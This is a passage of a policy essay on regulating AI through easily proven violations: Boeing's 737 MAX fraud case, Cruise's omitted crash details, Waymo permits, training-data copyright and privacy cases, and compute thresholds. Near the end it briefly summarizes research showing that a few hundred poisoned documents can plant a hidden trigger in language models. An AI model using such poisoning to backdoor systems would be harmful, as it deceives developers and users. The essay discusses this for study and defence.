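In 2011 Boeing began developing the 737 MAX, a more fuel-efficient version of one of its best-selling airliners. The plane's larger engines tended to make its nose rise in a high-speed wind-up turn, a corkscrew manoeuvre that matters for certification but that passengers never experience. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by adjusting the horizontal part of the tail. In its January 2021 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the U.S. Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that MCAS originally worked only at about 60 to 80 percent of the speed of sound. Boeing then extended it to speeds as low as 20 percent, so it could activate just after takeoff.

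MCAS also relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS could push the plane towards the ground, and do so again after the pilots pulled up. This happened on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the sea off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people, and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. Pilots could stop MCAS with a pair of cutout switches, but their manuals and training materials had not mentioned the system.

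Before American airlines could fly the MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide whether the design was safe and how much extra training pilots of the older 737 would need. Separate groups made the two decisions. The training decision mattered commercially because "Level B" training took a few hours on a tablet, while "Level D" required every pilot to train in a full-flight simulator. Boeing aimed to design a plane that would require no more than Level B.

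In August 2016 the training group provisionally chose Level B, believing that MCAS worked only in the extreme turn. That November, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX noticed it operating at low speed in a simulator. He told a colleague in an internal chat that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied, fairly at the time, that it wasn't a lie because nobody had told them, but neither man then corrected the FAA. The chief pilot twice asked the training group to delete MCAS from its report, saying that the system operated outside normal flight, and the group agreed.

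Other Boeing employees had told the FAA's design group about the change, but the people at the agency who were deciding on training didn't know about it. An AI regulator could create the same gap if one office tested models and another set the conditions for using them.

### The charge and the fine

On January 7, 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. They did not accuse it of designing a dangerous plane. The same day, they agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept the terms of a deferred prosecution agreement. After that deal failed, they made a second one, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025).

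| Boeing's obligation | 2021 agreement | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $243.6 million | A further $243.6 million |
| Compensation to airlines | $1.77 billion | None |
| Compensation to victims' families | $500 million | A further $444.5 million |
| Minimum spending on compliance, quality and safety | None set | $455 million |

Boeing's first agreement came to about $2.5 billion, but 70 percent of that was compensation for airlines that had lost money while their planes were grounded, and Boeing could deduct what it had already paid them. The fine was less than a tenth of the total. Prosecutors based it on the $243.6 million that Boeing thought simulator training would have cost. Sentencing guidelines allowed them to multiply that amount by between one and two. They used one in the first agreement and two in 2025, when they gave Boeing credit for the earlier payment.

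Under this method, Boeing would have faced the same range of fines if neither plane had crashed. Siemens's fine, by contrast, depended on the size of its bribes. A fine of one or two times the money saved is also a weak deterrent unless the company is very likely to be caught. The compensation Boeing owed because of the crashes made its deception far more expensive, but a company whose lie never leads to a disaster would not have to pay such compensation.

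The full fine of $487.2 million comes to about $1.4 million for each of the 346 people killed. In August 2026 a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of one victim (CP24, *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family*, 2026). Awards of that size for every victim would total about $10 billion, though juries vary. Boeing accepted full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in that trial (Finn, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash feels vindicated*, 2026), so it did eventually answer in court for the core harm, but in a civil suit rather than a criminal prosecution.

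Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot, was the only person to stand trial. A jury in Fort Worth acquitted him of wire fraud in March 2022. He mainly argued that he was a scapegoat for failures throughout the company. The internal chat looked like ideal evidence, but prosecutors still had to persuade a jury that he had meant to cheat someone. Even when a deception is easy to document, it can be hard to prove one employee guilty of it, especially if colleagues withheld information from that employee.

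### Did the deception cause the crashes?

The families of the dead learned of the 2021 agreement only after prosecutors signed it. In February 2020 the Justice Department had wrongly told a representative of the families that it was not investigating Boeing. It later apologised for what it called a miscommunication. Federal law gives crime victims a right to confer with prosecutors, but only if the crime "directly and proximately" harmed them. Prosecutors said the FAA was the only victim of the fraud, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog where the families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, wrote about the case. The government was therefore arguing that the crime it had charged had not caused the deaths.

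After hearing evidence on the question, Judge Reed O'Connor sided with the families in *Second Memorandum Opinion & Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2022). He reasoned that the training group would have required simulator training and kept MCAS in its report if it had known the truth. Because foreign regulators usually follow the FAA, the Indonesian and Ethiopian pilots would then have learned about MCAS and could have switched it off. Two facts supported his reasoning. The FAA did require simulator training once it understood the system. And on an earlier flight of the same Lion Air plane, MCAS misfired in the same way, but the crew landed safely after a third pilot in the cockpit helped them use the cutout switches.

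Prosecutors pointed to other causes of the crashes. Someone had installed the Lion Air plane's sensor incorrectly, and the airline had left maintenance problems unrepaired. By the time of the second crash, the whole industry knew about MCAS, and the FAA had issued emergency instructions for deactivating it. O'Connor answered that an accident can have several causes, and that Boeing employees went on misleading the FAA after the first crash. Prosecutors also argued that the two technical pilots didn't know what MCAS might do at low speed in a real flight. O'Connor replied that the two employees only had to foresee the general danger of poorly trained pilots.

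O'Connor's finding is stronger for the first crash than for the second. Ethiopian investigators reported in April 2019 that the crew of Flight 302 used the cutout switches but then could not adjust the tail by hand. Simulator practice might have helped them act sooner. The finding also rests on the civil standard of more likely than not, and on factual evidence from the families that neither Boeing nor the government contradicted. Even so, the deception probably contributed to at least one of the crashes. The false statement was a proxy violation for a dangerous design, but it also did harm itself by depriving pilots of a warning.

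### A confession that never reached trial

The ruling on causation did little to help the families, because O'Connor held in February 2023 that he had no power to change the agreement, even though prosecutors had violated the families' right to confer. The agreement's three-year term was nearly over when a panel blew off a 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight on January 5, 2024. In May the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. The Edge Malaysia reports that prosecutors also blamed the company for risky work in its factories and incomplete aircraft records.

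Boeing agreed to plead guilty in July 2024, and O'Connor rejected the deal that December. One reason was that Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of an independent monitor, who would check that the company kept its promises. He also objected to a clause about diversity in selecting the monitor. The Justice Department then stopped seeking a conviction. Under the 2025 agreement, the department would drop the charge, and Boeing would hire a compliance consultant of its own choosing.

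Prosecutors said that a trial might end in acquittal, as Forkner's had. In the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), O'Connor called this risk "unserious" because Boeing had signed a confession to every element of the crime. He thought Forkner's defence helped the case against the company, since it blamed the corporate culture. This is a generous reading of the confession, because in the 2021 agreement prosecutors had attributed the deception to two pilots and stated that it was neither widespread nor assisted by senior management.

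O'Connor also agreed with the families that the new deal failed to secure the accountability needed to protect passengers. He dismissed the case anyway on November 6, 2025, because binding precedent did not let him refuse the prosecutors' request over a disagreement about the public interest. He could refuse only if they had acted in bad faith, for example by taking a bribe, or had given no real reasons.

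The families lost their appeal on March 31, 2026. A three-judge panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that the challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had already ended it. The panel also found that a video call in May 2025 had satisfied the families' right to confer about the second agreement, and that it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal. The court refused in May 2026 to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

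In *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), Cassell harshly criticizes the court for telling the families that it was too late for a remedy after telling them in 2023 that it was too early. Some families supported the 2025 agreement, though, and a lawyer for more than 60 of them told O'Connor that prosecutors had consulted them reasonably.

The government damaged its legitimacy by changing its position on Boeing. Prosecutors said in 2021 that the company did not need a monitor, insisted on one in 2024, and accepted a consultant in 2025. This differs from the legitimacy problem that Richman and Stuntz describe, because nobody doubted why the government was pursuing Boeing. A regulator that chooses a proxy charge because it is easy to prove loses much of the advantage if it then seems unwilling to prove it.

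### What changed in the plane

Boeing made MCAS safer, but not because of the prosecution. The redesigned system is less powerful and compares signals from two sensors, as Fortune (2024) reports. Boeing had already proposed changes after the Lion Air crash, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, and after the second crash regulators around the world grounded the MAX until the redesign was finished. The FAA cleared the plane in November 2020, about 20 months after the American grounding and two months before prosecutors announced any charge.

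The 2021 agreement dealt mostly with fraud. Boeing promised codes of conduct, staff training and a way for employees to report violations. It had already created a safety committee on its board and made all its engineers report to the chief engineer, which might improve its designs. But a panel blew off one of its planes in 2024, which suggests that a programme to stop employees from lying to regulators will not necessarily stop them from building a plane badly. The 2025 agreement also required Boeing to connect its anti-fraud programme to its safety and quality work.

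A prosecutor who charges an AI developer with filing a false report could run into the same difficulty. The natural remedy for a false report is more accurate reporting, so a regulator would need a separate power, like an aviation regulator's power to ground planes, to force a change to the model itself.

### What Cruise left out

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in downtown San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The driver fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and began pulling the car over, as it was designed to do after a minor crash. The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to about 7 miles per hour, before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

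Cruise staff spoke to officials the next day. A review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that the staff had planned to show a video of the whole event instead of describing it. Internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. Cruise also gave journalists an account that ended with the car braking. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive the regulators.

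| Authority | What Cruise told it | Sanction | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Showed a video. The department says it ended at the first stop, while Cruise says it included the dragging | Suspended driverless permits, October 2023 | None |
| California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides | Described the crash by phone without the dragging, then sent the full video about two weeks later | Settlement, June 2024 | $112,500 |
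| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Filed written crash reports that omitted the dragging | Consent order, September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| Federal prosecutors | Charged Cruise over its false report to NHTSA | Deferred prosecution agreement, November 2024 | $500,000 |

Deception can be hard to prove if it happens in a meeting. The department and Cruise still disagree about what officials saw in the video. The written report was much easier to prove false, because anyone could compare it with the recording. An AI regulator should therefore require a written account of any serious incident, so that it can later check the account against the logs.

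The three fines total about $2.1 million. According to news reports, Cruise settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million. Boeing also paid more in private claims over the harm than in fines for the deception.

Cruise's omissions came after the crash, so they could not have caused it, but they may have prolonged the danger. Cruise kept running driverless cars for about three weeks with software that could make the same mistake. Officials might have taken the cars off the road sooner if they had understood the dragging on the first day. There is no sign that anyone else was hurt in this way during those weeks, so the argument for a severe penalty is weaker than it was for Boeing, but a regulator can't know in advance which omissions will be harmless.

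Cruise did change the design. In November 2023 it recalled 950 cars to update their software so that they would stay still after a crash of this kind. California had already taken its cars off the road, but Cruise had not yet paid any fine. NHTSA's later order focused on reporting, though it also required Cruise to describe its software updates and how its cars complied with traffic laws.

The consequences for Cruise went far beyond the fines. It stopped driverless service nationwide within days of losing its California permits. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and in December it dismissed nine senior staff and cut about a quarter of its workforce. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it, and moved the technology into its driver-assistance work.

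Cruise's false reporting may not have been what ended its robotaxi business. General Motors said it stopped funding the business because of the time and money it still needed and because of growing competition. The Department of Motor Vehicles had earlier suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the company had misrepresented safety information and that its cars were not safe for public operation. The safety finding might have been enough on its own to justify the suspension.

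### Permits and the burden of proof

Three years later, California acted on driving behaviour alone. On November 11, 2026, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, according to a November 2026 Fortune article, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to serve city streets.

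The state was able to act without a proxy violation because a company needs its permission to run driverless cars. It did not need to find a false report, trace an injury to the software or show that Waymo's engineers had been careless. Under California's vehicle code, the Department of Motor Vehicles approves an application only once the company has submitted enough information and testing to satisfy the department that the cars are safe. If the cars later behave dangerously, the department can suspend or restrict the permit. The company can contest that decision, but its cars stay off the road in the meantime, and it has to persuade the department that it has fixed the problem.

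A hypothetical case shows the effect on the burden of proof. Suppose the evidence leaves a 20 percent chance that a company's cars cannot handle road closures. An agency trying to fine the company for running dangerous cars would lose, because it would have to show that the danger was more likely than not. But if the company had to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars were safe, it would lose on the same evidence. The result depends on who has to prove what whenever the chance of danger is between 5 and 50 percent, and many disputes about AI models probably fall in that range.

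A permit decision also carries less blame than a conviction, so Moore's objection to punishing people on weak evidence has little force here. The state can fit the restriction to the problem, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways but still allowed it on city streets.

The main risk is that a cautious agency will keep out something that would save lives. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, also reported in the Fortune article, found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. If people who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway drive themselves instead, the restriction could cause more injuries than it prevents. But an average over all those miles is weak evidence of how the cars behave at a freeway closure, and a short restriction while engineers fix a known fault carries less of this risk than a long one.

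Pretextual enforcement is also possible under a permit system. Officials who dislike a company could delay its application or demand another test, and the company might find this harder to challenge than a fine because the agency never has to accuse it of anything. Published criteria, deadlines and a quick appeal would reduce the risk.

Robotaxis suit this kind of regulation unusually well. They drive in public, where police and passengers can see a car enter a closed road, and the operator can recall the whole fleet within hours. People mostly use language models in private, and experts may disagree about whether an answer was dangerous. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, cannot recall them. A permit requirement for AI models would have to apply before release, and the legislature or agency would first have to decide which tests a developer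 must pass.

Permits can't replace rules against deception either. Boeing already needed the FAA's permission to sell the MAX to American airlines, and it got the training decision it wanted by withholding what its pilots knew. When a company has to prove that its product is safe, it has more reason to hide bad results, and the regulator depends more on what the company submits. A penalty for false statements then helps protect the permit decision.

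## Training data: pirated books, privacy fines and disclosure duties

Boeing's deception concealed a feature that made its plane dangerous. A developer that trains a model on pirated books has also broken the law, and its own files can often prove it, but the violation has much less to do with any danger the model poses. A safety regulator might still be tempted to use it, since a case about pirated books has cost one AI developer $1.5 billion and American regulators have made companies delete models because of the data used to train them. Unlike a fine, deletion takes the model out of use.

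### Two rulings about the same books

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books without permission. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided the main legal questions in June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). He treated training on books and collecting them as separate uses, and reached opposite conclusions about them.

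Judge Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, an exception to copyright that depends partly on whether the copier creates something new. He called the training "exceedingly transformative" because the models learned statistical relationships between pieces of text to write new text. The authors who sued Anthropic did not claim that Claude had ever given a user a copy of their work. Alsup also ruled that Anthropic could scan print books it had bought, because each digital copy replaced a paper one that the company destroyed.

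Alsup ruled against Anthropic on the pirated copies. The company had downloaded more than seven million of them to build a permanent library, and kept them even after deciding not to train on them. He held that using some of the books for training did not excuse this, and doubted that any developer could justify pirating a book it could have bought.

Anthropic's own records made the downloads easy to prove. Ben Mann, a co-founder, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books, in early 2021, then at least five million copies of books from the pirate site Library Genesis that June. The company downloaded at least two million more from another pirate library in July 2022. Most of the Books3 filenames identified the book. For the other two collections, Anthropic also downloaded catalogues of titles, authors and ISBNs, which a lawyer could search for an author's name without knowing anything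 about language models.

Even in a case about data, it was much harder to establish which books had trained which model than which books Anthropic had acquired. Anthropic gave the authors a spreadsheet showing what was in various training sets, then took it back in April 2025, and the two sides were still arguing about it when Alsup ruled. He held the gaps in the evidence against Anthropic, which had to prove its use was fair.

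Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) reported that the piracy claims were heading for trial. Anthropic instead settled them for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The number of books is far below seven million, mainly because many files were duplicates and only books with registered copyrights qualified. By the time Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on July 20, 2026, authors or publishers had claimed about 91 percent of the books. She rejected arguments that the sum was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

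The sum is large because copyright law sets damages per work. A court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each one, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 482,000 books, the possible total ran from about $360 million to $72 billion. The damages did not depend on how Claude behaves. The authors were seeking payment for their own injury, so for them the piracy was the core harm. It would be a proxy violation only for a regulator whose real concern was the model.

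### What piracy reveals about a model

Such a regulator would learn very little about the model from the piracy, since a pirated book contains the same text as a purchased one. Anthropic later bought and scanned print copies of every book at issue in the case.

The piracy might instead be a sign, though probably a weak one, that the company also cuts corners on safety. Alsup quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on wanting to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of buying books. Piracy helps identify dangerous developers only if it is more common among them than among safe ones. As an invented example, suppose that 10 percent of developers are dangerous, and that 60 percent of the dangerous ones and 50 percent of the others used pirated books. Finding piracy would then raise the chance that a developer is dangerous from 10 percent to about 12 percent. Anthropic itself is a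 reason to expect a weak link, since it downloaded the books but also gave METR unusually deep access to its internal data.

The law on training is also less settled than the evidence of downloads. An earlier decision went against ROSS Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's case summaries to train a rival legal search tool. Alsup distinguished that case because ROSS's tool did not generate text. The Rio Times article *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court agreed in September 2026 that ROSS's use was not fair use, but left the question about generative AI open. A regulator that based a safety case on unlawful training could wait years to find out whether the training broke the law.

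### Italy's order and Italy's fine

European regulators can also use privacy law to take action over training data. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began investigating OpenAI after a bug on March 20, 2023 showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI said names, email addresses and partial card details might also have been visible. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) describes what followed.

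On March 30, 2023, the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. Besides its concern about the leak, the authority thought that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data, that ChatGPT made inaccurate statements about people, and that children could receive unsuitable answers because nobody checked users' ages. Twelve days later it offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions. By April 28 OpenAI reported that it had published an explanation of its training, created a form for people who objected to the use of their data, and started asking users their age. OpenAI then restored access to ChatGPT in Italy.

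The authority adopted a €15 million fine in November 2024 and announced it that December. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. The judgment of the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), the court that heard OpenAI's challenge, lists the grounds:

- OpenAI had not notified the authority of the March 2023 data breach.
- It had not proved that it identified a legal basis for training before it started.
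- Its privacy policy did not tell people enough.
- It had no system for checking users' ages.
- It had not carried out the information campaign that the authority ordered in 2023.

The second ground avoids the question of whether training on personal data from the internet is lawful, which lawyers can argue about at length. The European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, requires a company to be able to demonstrate that it complies, so the authority could charge OpenAI with having no proof that it had settled the matter in advance. Dated documents are good evidence on that point. The first draft of the privacy assessment that OpenAI submitted was dated February 24, 2023, almost three months after it released ChatGPT.

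The court annulled the whole decision, including the fine, on March 18, 2026, because the wrong regulator had made it. Under the GDPR, a company deals mainly with the regulator of the EU country where it is established. The Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on February 15, 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The court held that the Garante should then have handed the case over.

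The court's full reasons, published in May, show that the judge never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, as the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga pointed out, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the ruling, had incorrectly described it as overturning the substance of the decision. The Garante had already sent Ireland its files on the violations it considered to be continuing, so the Irish regulator may still rule on some of the same conduct.

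The temporary order changed ChatGPT within a month, while the fine came more than a year and a half later and produced nothing. This supports giving an AI regulator the power to halt a product on provisional evidence, as California can with robotaxis. It also shows that a case based on an easily proven breach can fail for reasons unrelated to proof. If several agencies can act against the same developer, the legislature should decide in advance which one takes the case. The changes to ChatGPT were modest. A user under 13 could still get in by typing a false date of birth, and none of the nine conditions concerned what ChatGPT could help an adult do.

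### Orders to delete the model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, has required companies to delete models and algorithms along with the data used to build them. This remedy lasts longer than a temporary halt. Lawyers call it algorithmic disgorgement because the company has to give up what it gained from the violation.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete | Other sanctions |
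|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, a photo storage app (2021) | Misled customers about its use of facial recognition, and kept photos after they closed their accounts | Those photos, face data taken without consent, and facial recognition models built with customers' photos | No fine |
| WW, formerly Weight Watchers (2022) | Collected data from children under 13 through a diet app without proper parental consent | The data and any algorithms derived from it | $1.5 million |
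| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain (2023) | Used facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, without reasonable safeguards | The images and any algorithms built from them | Five-year ban on facial recognition for surveillance |

A company that expects a model to earn $500 million will pay a $50 million fine over its training data and keep selling the model. An order to delete the model ends both the earnings and any danger the model posed, even if the regulator could never have proved the danger. A regulator that suspects a model is dangerous could therefore use a breach of privacy law to have it deleted.

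That makes deletion an unusually tempting remedy for pretextual enforcement. The loss to the developer can be as severe as any penalty for releasing a dangerous model, even though the regulator has proved only a consent violation. Rite Aid is the easiest of the three cases to defend, because the FTC alleged that false matches had led store staff to follow, search or publicly accuse people, which was the main harm. The cases against Everalbum and WW were about how the companies obtained and used data. Deletion was still fair there, since the companies would otherwise have kept the benefit of what they took, but the FTC did not have to show that the algorithms were dangerous.

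After a deletion order, a company can also collect the data again lawfully and train a new model with the same abilities. Anthropic already had scanned copies of the authors' books, so an order to delete Claude would have delayed the company and made it spend a great deal of computing on retraining, without making the replacement any safer. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy its pirated files but not its models. If a model's weights are public, an order can't delete other people's copies.

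The remedy is harder to justify for a large language model than for a face recognition system built mostly from one app's photos. Unlawful material may be a tiny share of the text a language model was trained on, and millions of people may be using the model for harmless work. All three companies agreed to their orders, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could impose such an order without a company's consent.

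### California's disclosure law and xAI's challenge

California makes developers describe their training data instead of waiting to punish them for how they got it. AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires a public summary of the data behind generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer paid for them, and whether and why the developer cleaned them.

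The law does not require a list of individual works, and it sets no penalty of its own. California would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law. A missing summary would be easy to prove because anyone can check the developer's website. Proving that a summary is inadequate would be harder, because the law requires only a "high-level summary" and doesn't specify how detailed it must be.

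Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law in December 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI mainly argues that the state would be taking its trade secrets without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids, and that the state is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment.

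xAI's trade secret argument depends on how much the law requires developers to disclose. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) notes, against xAI, that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries too general to reveal much. If those satisfy the state, xAI would have to explain why its own summary would reveal more. But the law also covers models released before it existed, when developers may have expected to keep such information secret, and Sokhansanj thinks this helps xAI.

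The First Amendment dispute is about how strictly a court should examine the law. American courts are usually lenient towards rules that make companies state plain facts about their products. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports California, compares the summaries to an ingredient label. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also argues for a relaxed standard. xAI wants the strictest standard, under which the state would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it.

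Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues. He applied an intermediate standard and wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", as quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). To have the law suspended, a company must show that it is likely to win. He also faulted xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

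The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and the law remained in force. A broad ruling for xAI could also weaken the transparency duties in other AI laws, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* points out.

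California's best legal defence is that the summaries reveal very little, which is also the main complaint about them. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary describes the data for all its systems together, under headings such as public material, partner data, user data and synthetic data. These headings are too general to show whether a model was trained on virology material.

### How developers respond

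Enforcing data law also changes what developers do, and some of the changes are unhelpful. One is that they have to pay for lawful data. Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on print books after it stopped relying on pirate sites. Alsup noted that it could have managed without such books by paying for staff writers and more computing, for example, which would have cost more. A company with over a billion dollars in annual revenue can afford either, but a small company or a university often cannot. Anthropic could also afford its settlement, since it announced that it had raised $13 billion from investors in the same month that it agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

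It is reasonable for developers to pay for what they use, and authors have a right to the money. But as a safety measure, these payments burden the wrong companies. They hardly slow the richest developers, which train the most capable models, and they may drive out smaller ones whose models pose less risk. A regulator may find it easier to supervise five large companies than fifty small ones, but a legislature that wants fewer developers should say so and decide which ones to license.

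A second response is to keep fewer records. Anthropic could easily have avoided keeping the catalogues and internal messages that made the case against it so easy to prove, and other companies' lawyers will have noticed. Developers also have reasons to be vague when they answer questions about data. In a copyright case against Meta, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it had used for training. The judge said this seemed "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. If heavy penalties for unlawful sources lead developers to keep poorer records of all their sources, investigators will have less evidence when they later need to know what a dangerous model learned.

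There is no sign that any of these cases made a model less capable of harm. The Anthropic settlement paid authors, the Italian order improved privacy notices, and AB 2013 produced web pages about training data. None of these measures was designed to reduce dangerous capabilities, so a safety regulator has good reason not to count them as safety enforcement.

### Tracing hazardous knowledge

The best argument for caring about training data is that it affects what a model can do. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. For some of the models, they removed documents about potentially dangerous biology from the training data. Those models knew much less about the subject and did about as well as the others on unrelated tasks.

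The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this far better than models given safeguards only after training. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), from Anthropic, reported a smaller effect. Filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons cut a model's margin over random guessing on harmful questions by about a third.

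The sources of training data can matter as well as its subjects. Souly and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, but an attacker might try to cause something worse. In 2023 the Stanford researcher David Thiel found child sexual abuse images through LAION-5B, a dataset that developers had used to train image generators. He could do this because the dataset's makers had published its list of links. If a model turns out to have a planted trigger or a dangerous skill, good records of its training data would help investigators find the documents responsible and warn other developers that used them.

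This argument supports keeping records of data, but not using unlawful sourcing as a proxy for danger. The filters in these experiments selected documents by content, regardless of how they were obtained. An investigator who looked only for piracy would find a pirated detective novel, which would pass the filters, but miss a lawfully published paper on making a virus more transmissible, which the filters might remove.

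A regulator interested in safety would do better to require a detailed inventory of training documents and the filters applied to them, and to let the developer keep it confidential. Confidentiality would avoid most of the trade secret problem in AB 2013 and give the developer less reason to be vague. AB 2013 comes closest to this when it requires developers to say whether and why they cleaned their data, but a developer can truthfully answer that it removed duplicates. With a full inventory, a regulator alarmed by a model's results on a biology test could check within days whether the developer had searched for hazardous papers. Failure to keep the inventory would be easy to prove and clearly related to safety.

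Even so, an inventory would explain only part of what a model can do. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, so a model with access to a search engine could look up some of what its developer had left out. Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. A developer can remove papers on pathogens and still have a useful model, but attacking a computer network takes many of the same skills as ordinary programming, and developers are unlikely to remove all code from the training data.

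## Compute reporting and chip export controls

In several laws, lawmakers use training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, to decide which developers must report to them. Training compute is simpler to report than a data inventory, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. But it doesn't show whether a model can help someone make a virus more transmissible.

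A developer has to budget for a large training run before it starts, so it knows roughly how much computing power the run will use months before anyone can test the finished model. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider and the electricity company will also have records of the run. For example, renting 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days at an assumed $2 per chip per hour costs $144 million, and the chips and their cooling draw more than 40 megawatts throughout. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that governments can keep computing power away from particular buyers, partly because so few companies make the chips.

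A training run doesn't injure anyone by itself, so a law that punishes a company for failing to report one comes close to creating a proxy offence. This offence is easier to defend than most proxy offences because the regulator can receive the report before the company releases the model to the public.

### Where the lines are

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first American reporting threshold for AI training at 10^26 operations. Companies had to report to the government any training above that threshold, how they would protect the finished model from theft, and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its detailed reporting rule.

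Five days earlier, the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, had used the same number in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework would have required a company to get a licence to export the weights of an unpublished model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. In November 2026 it formally withdrew most of the framework, including the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

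The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. California's frontier AI law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, though its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

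Developers rarely stop training a model after the first long run, so the laws also have to settle what to do about later work.

| Rule | Threshold | How it counts later fine-tuning | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
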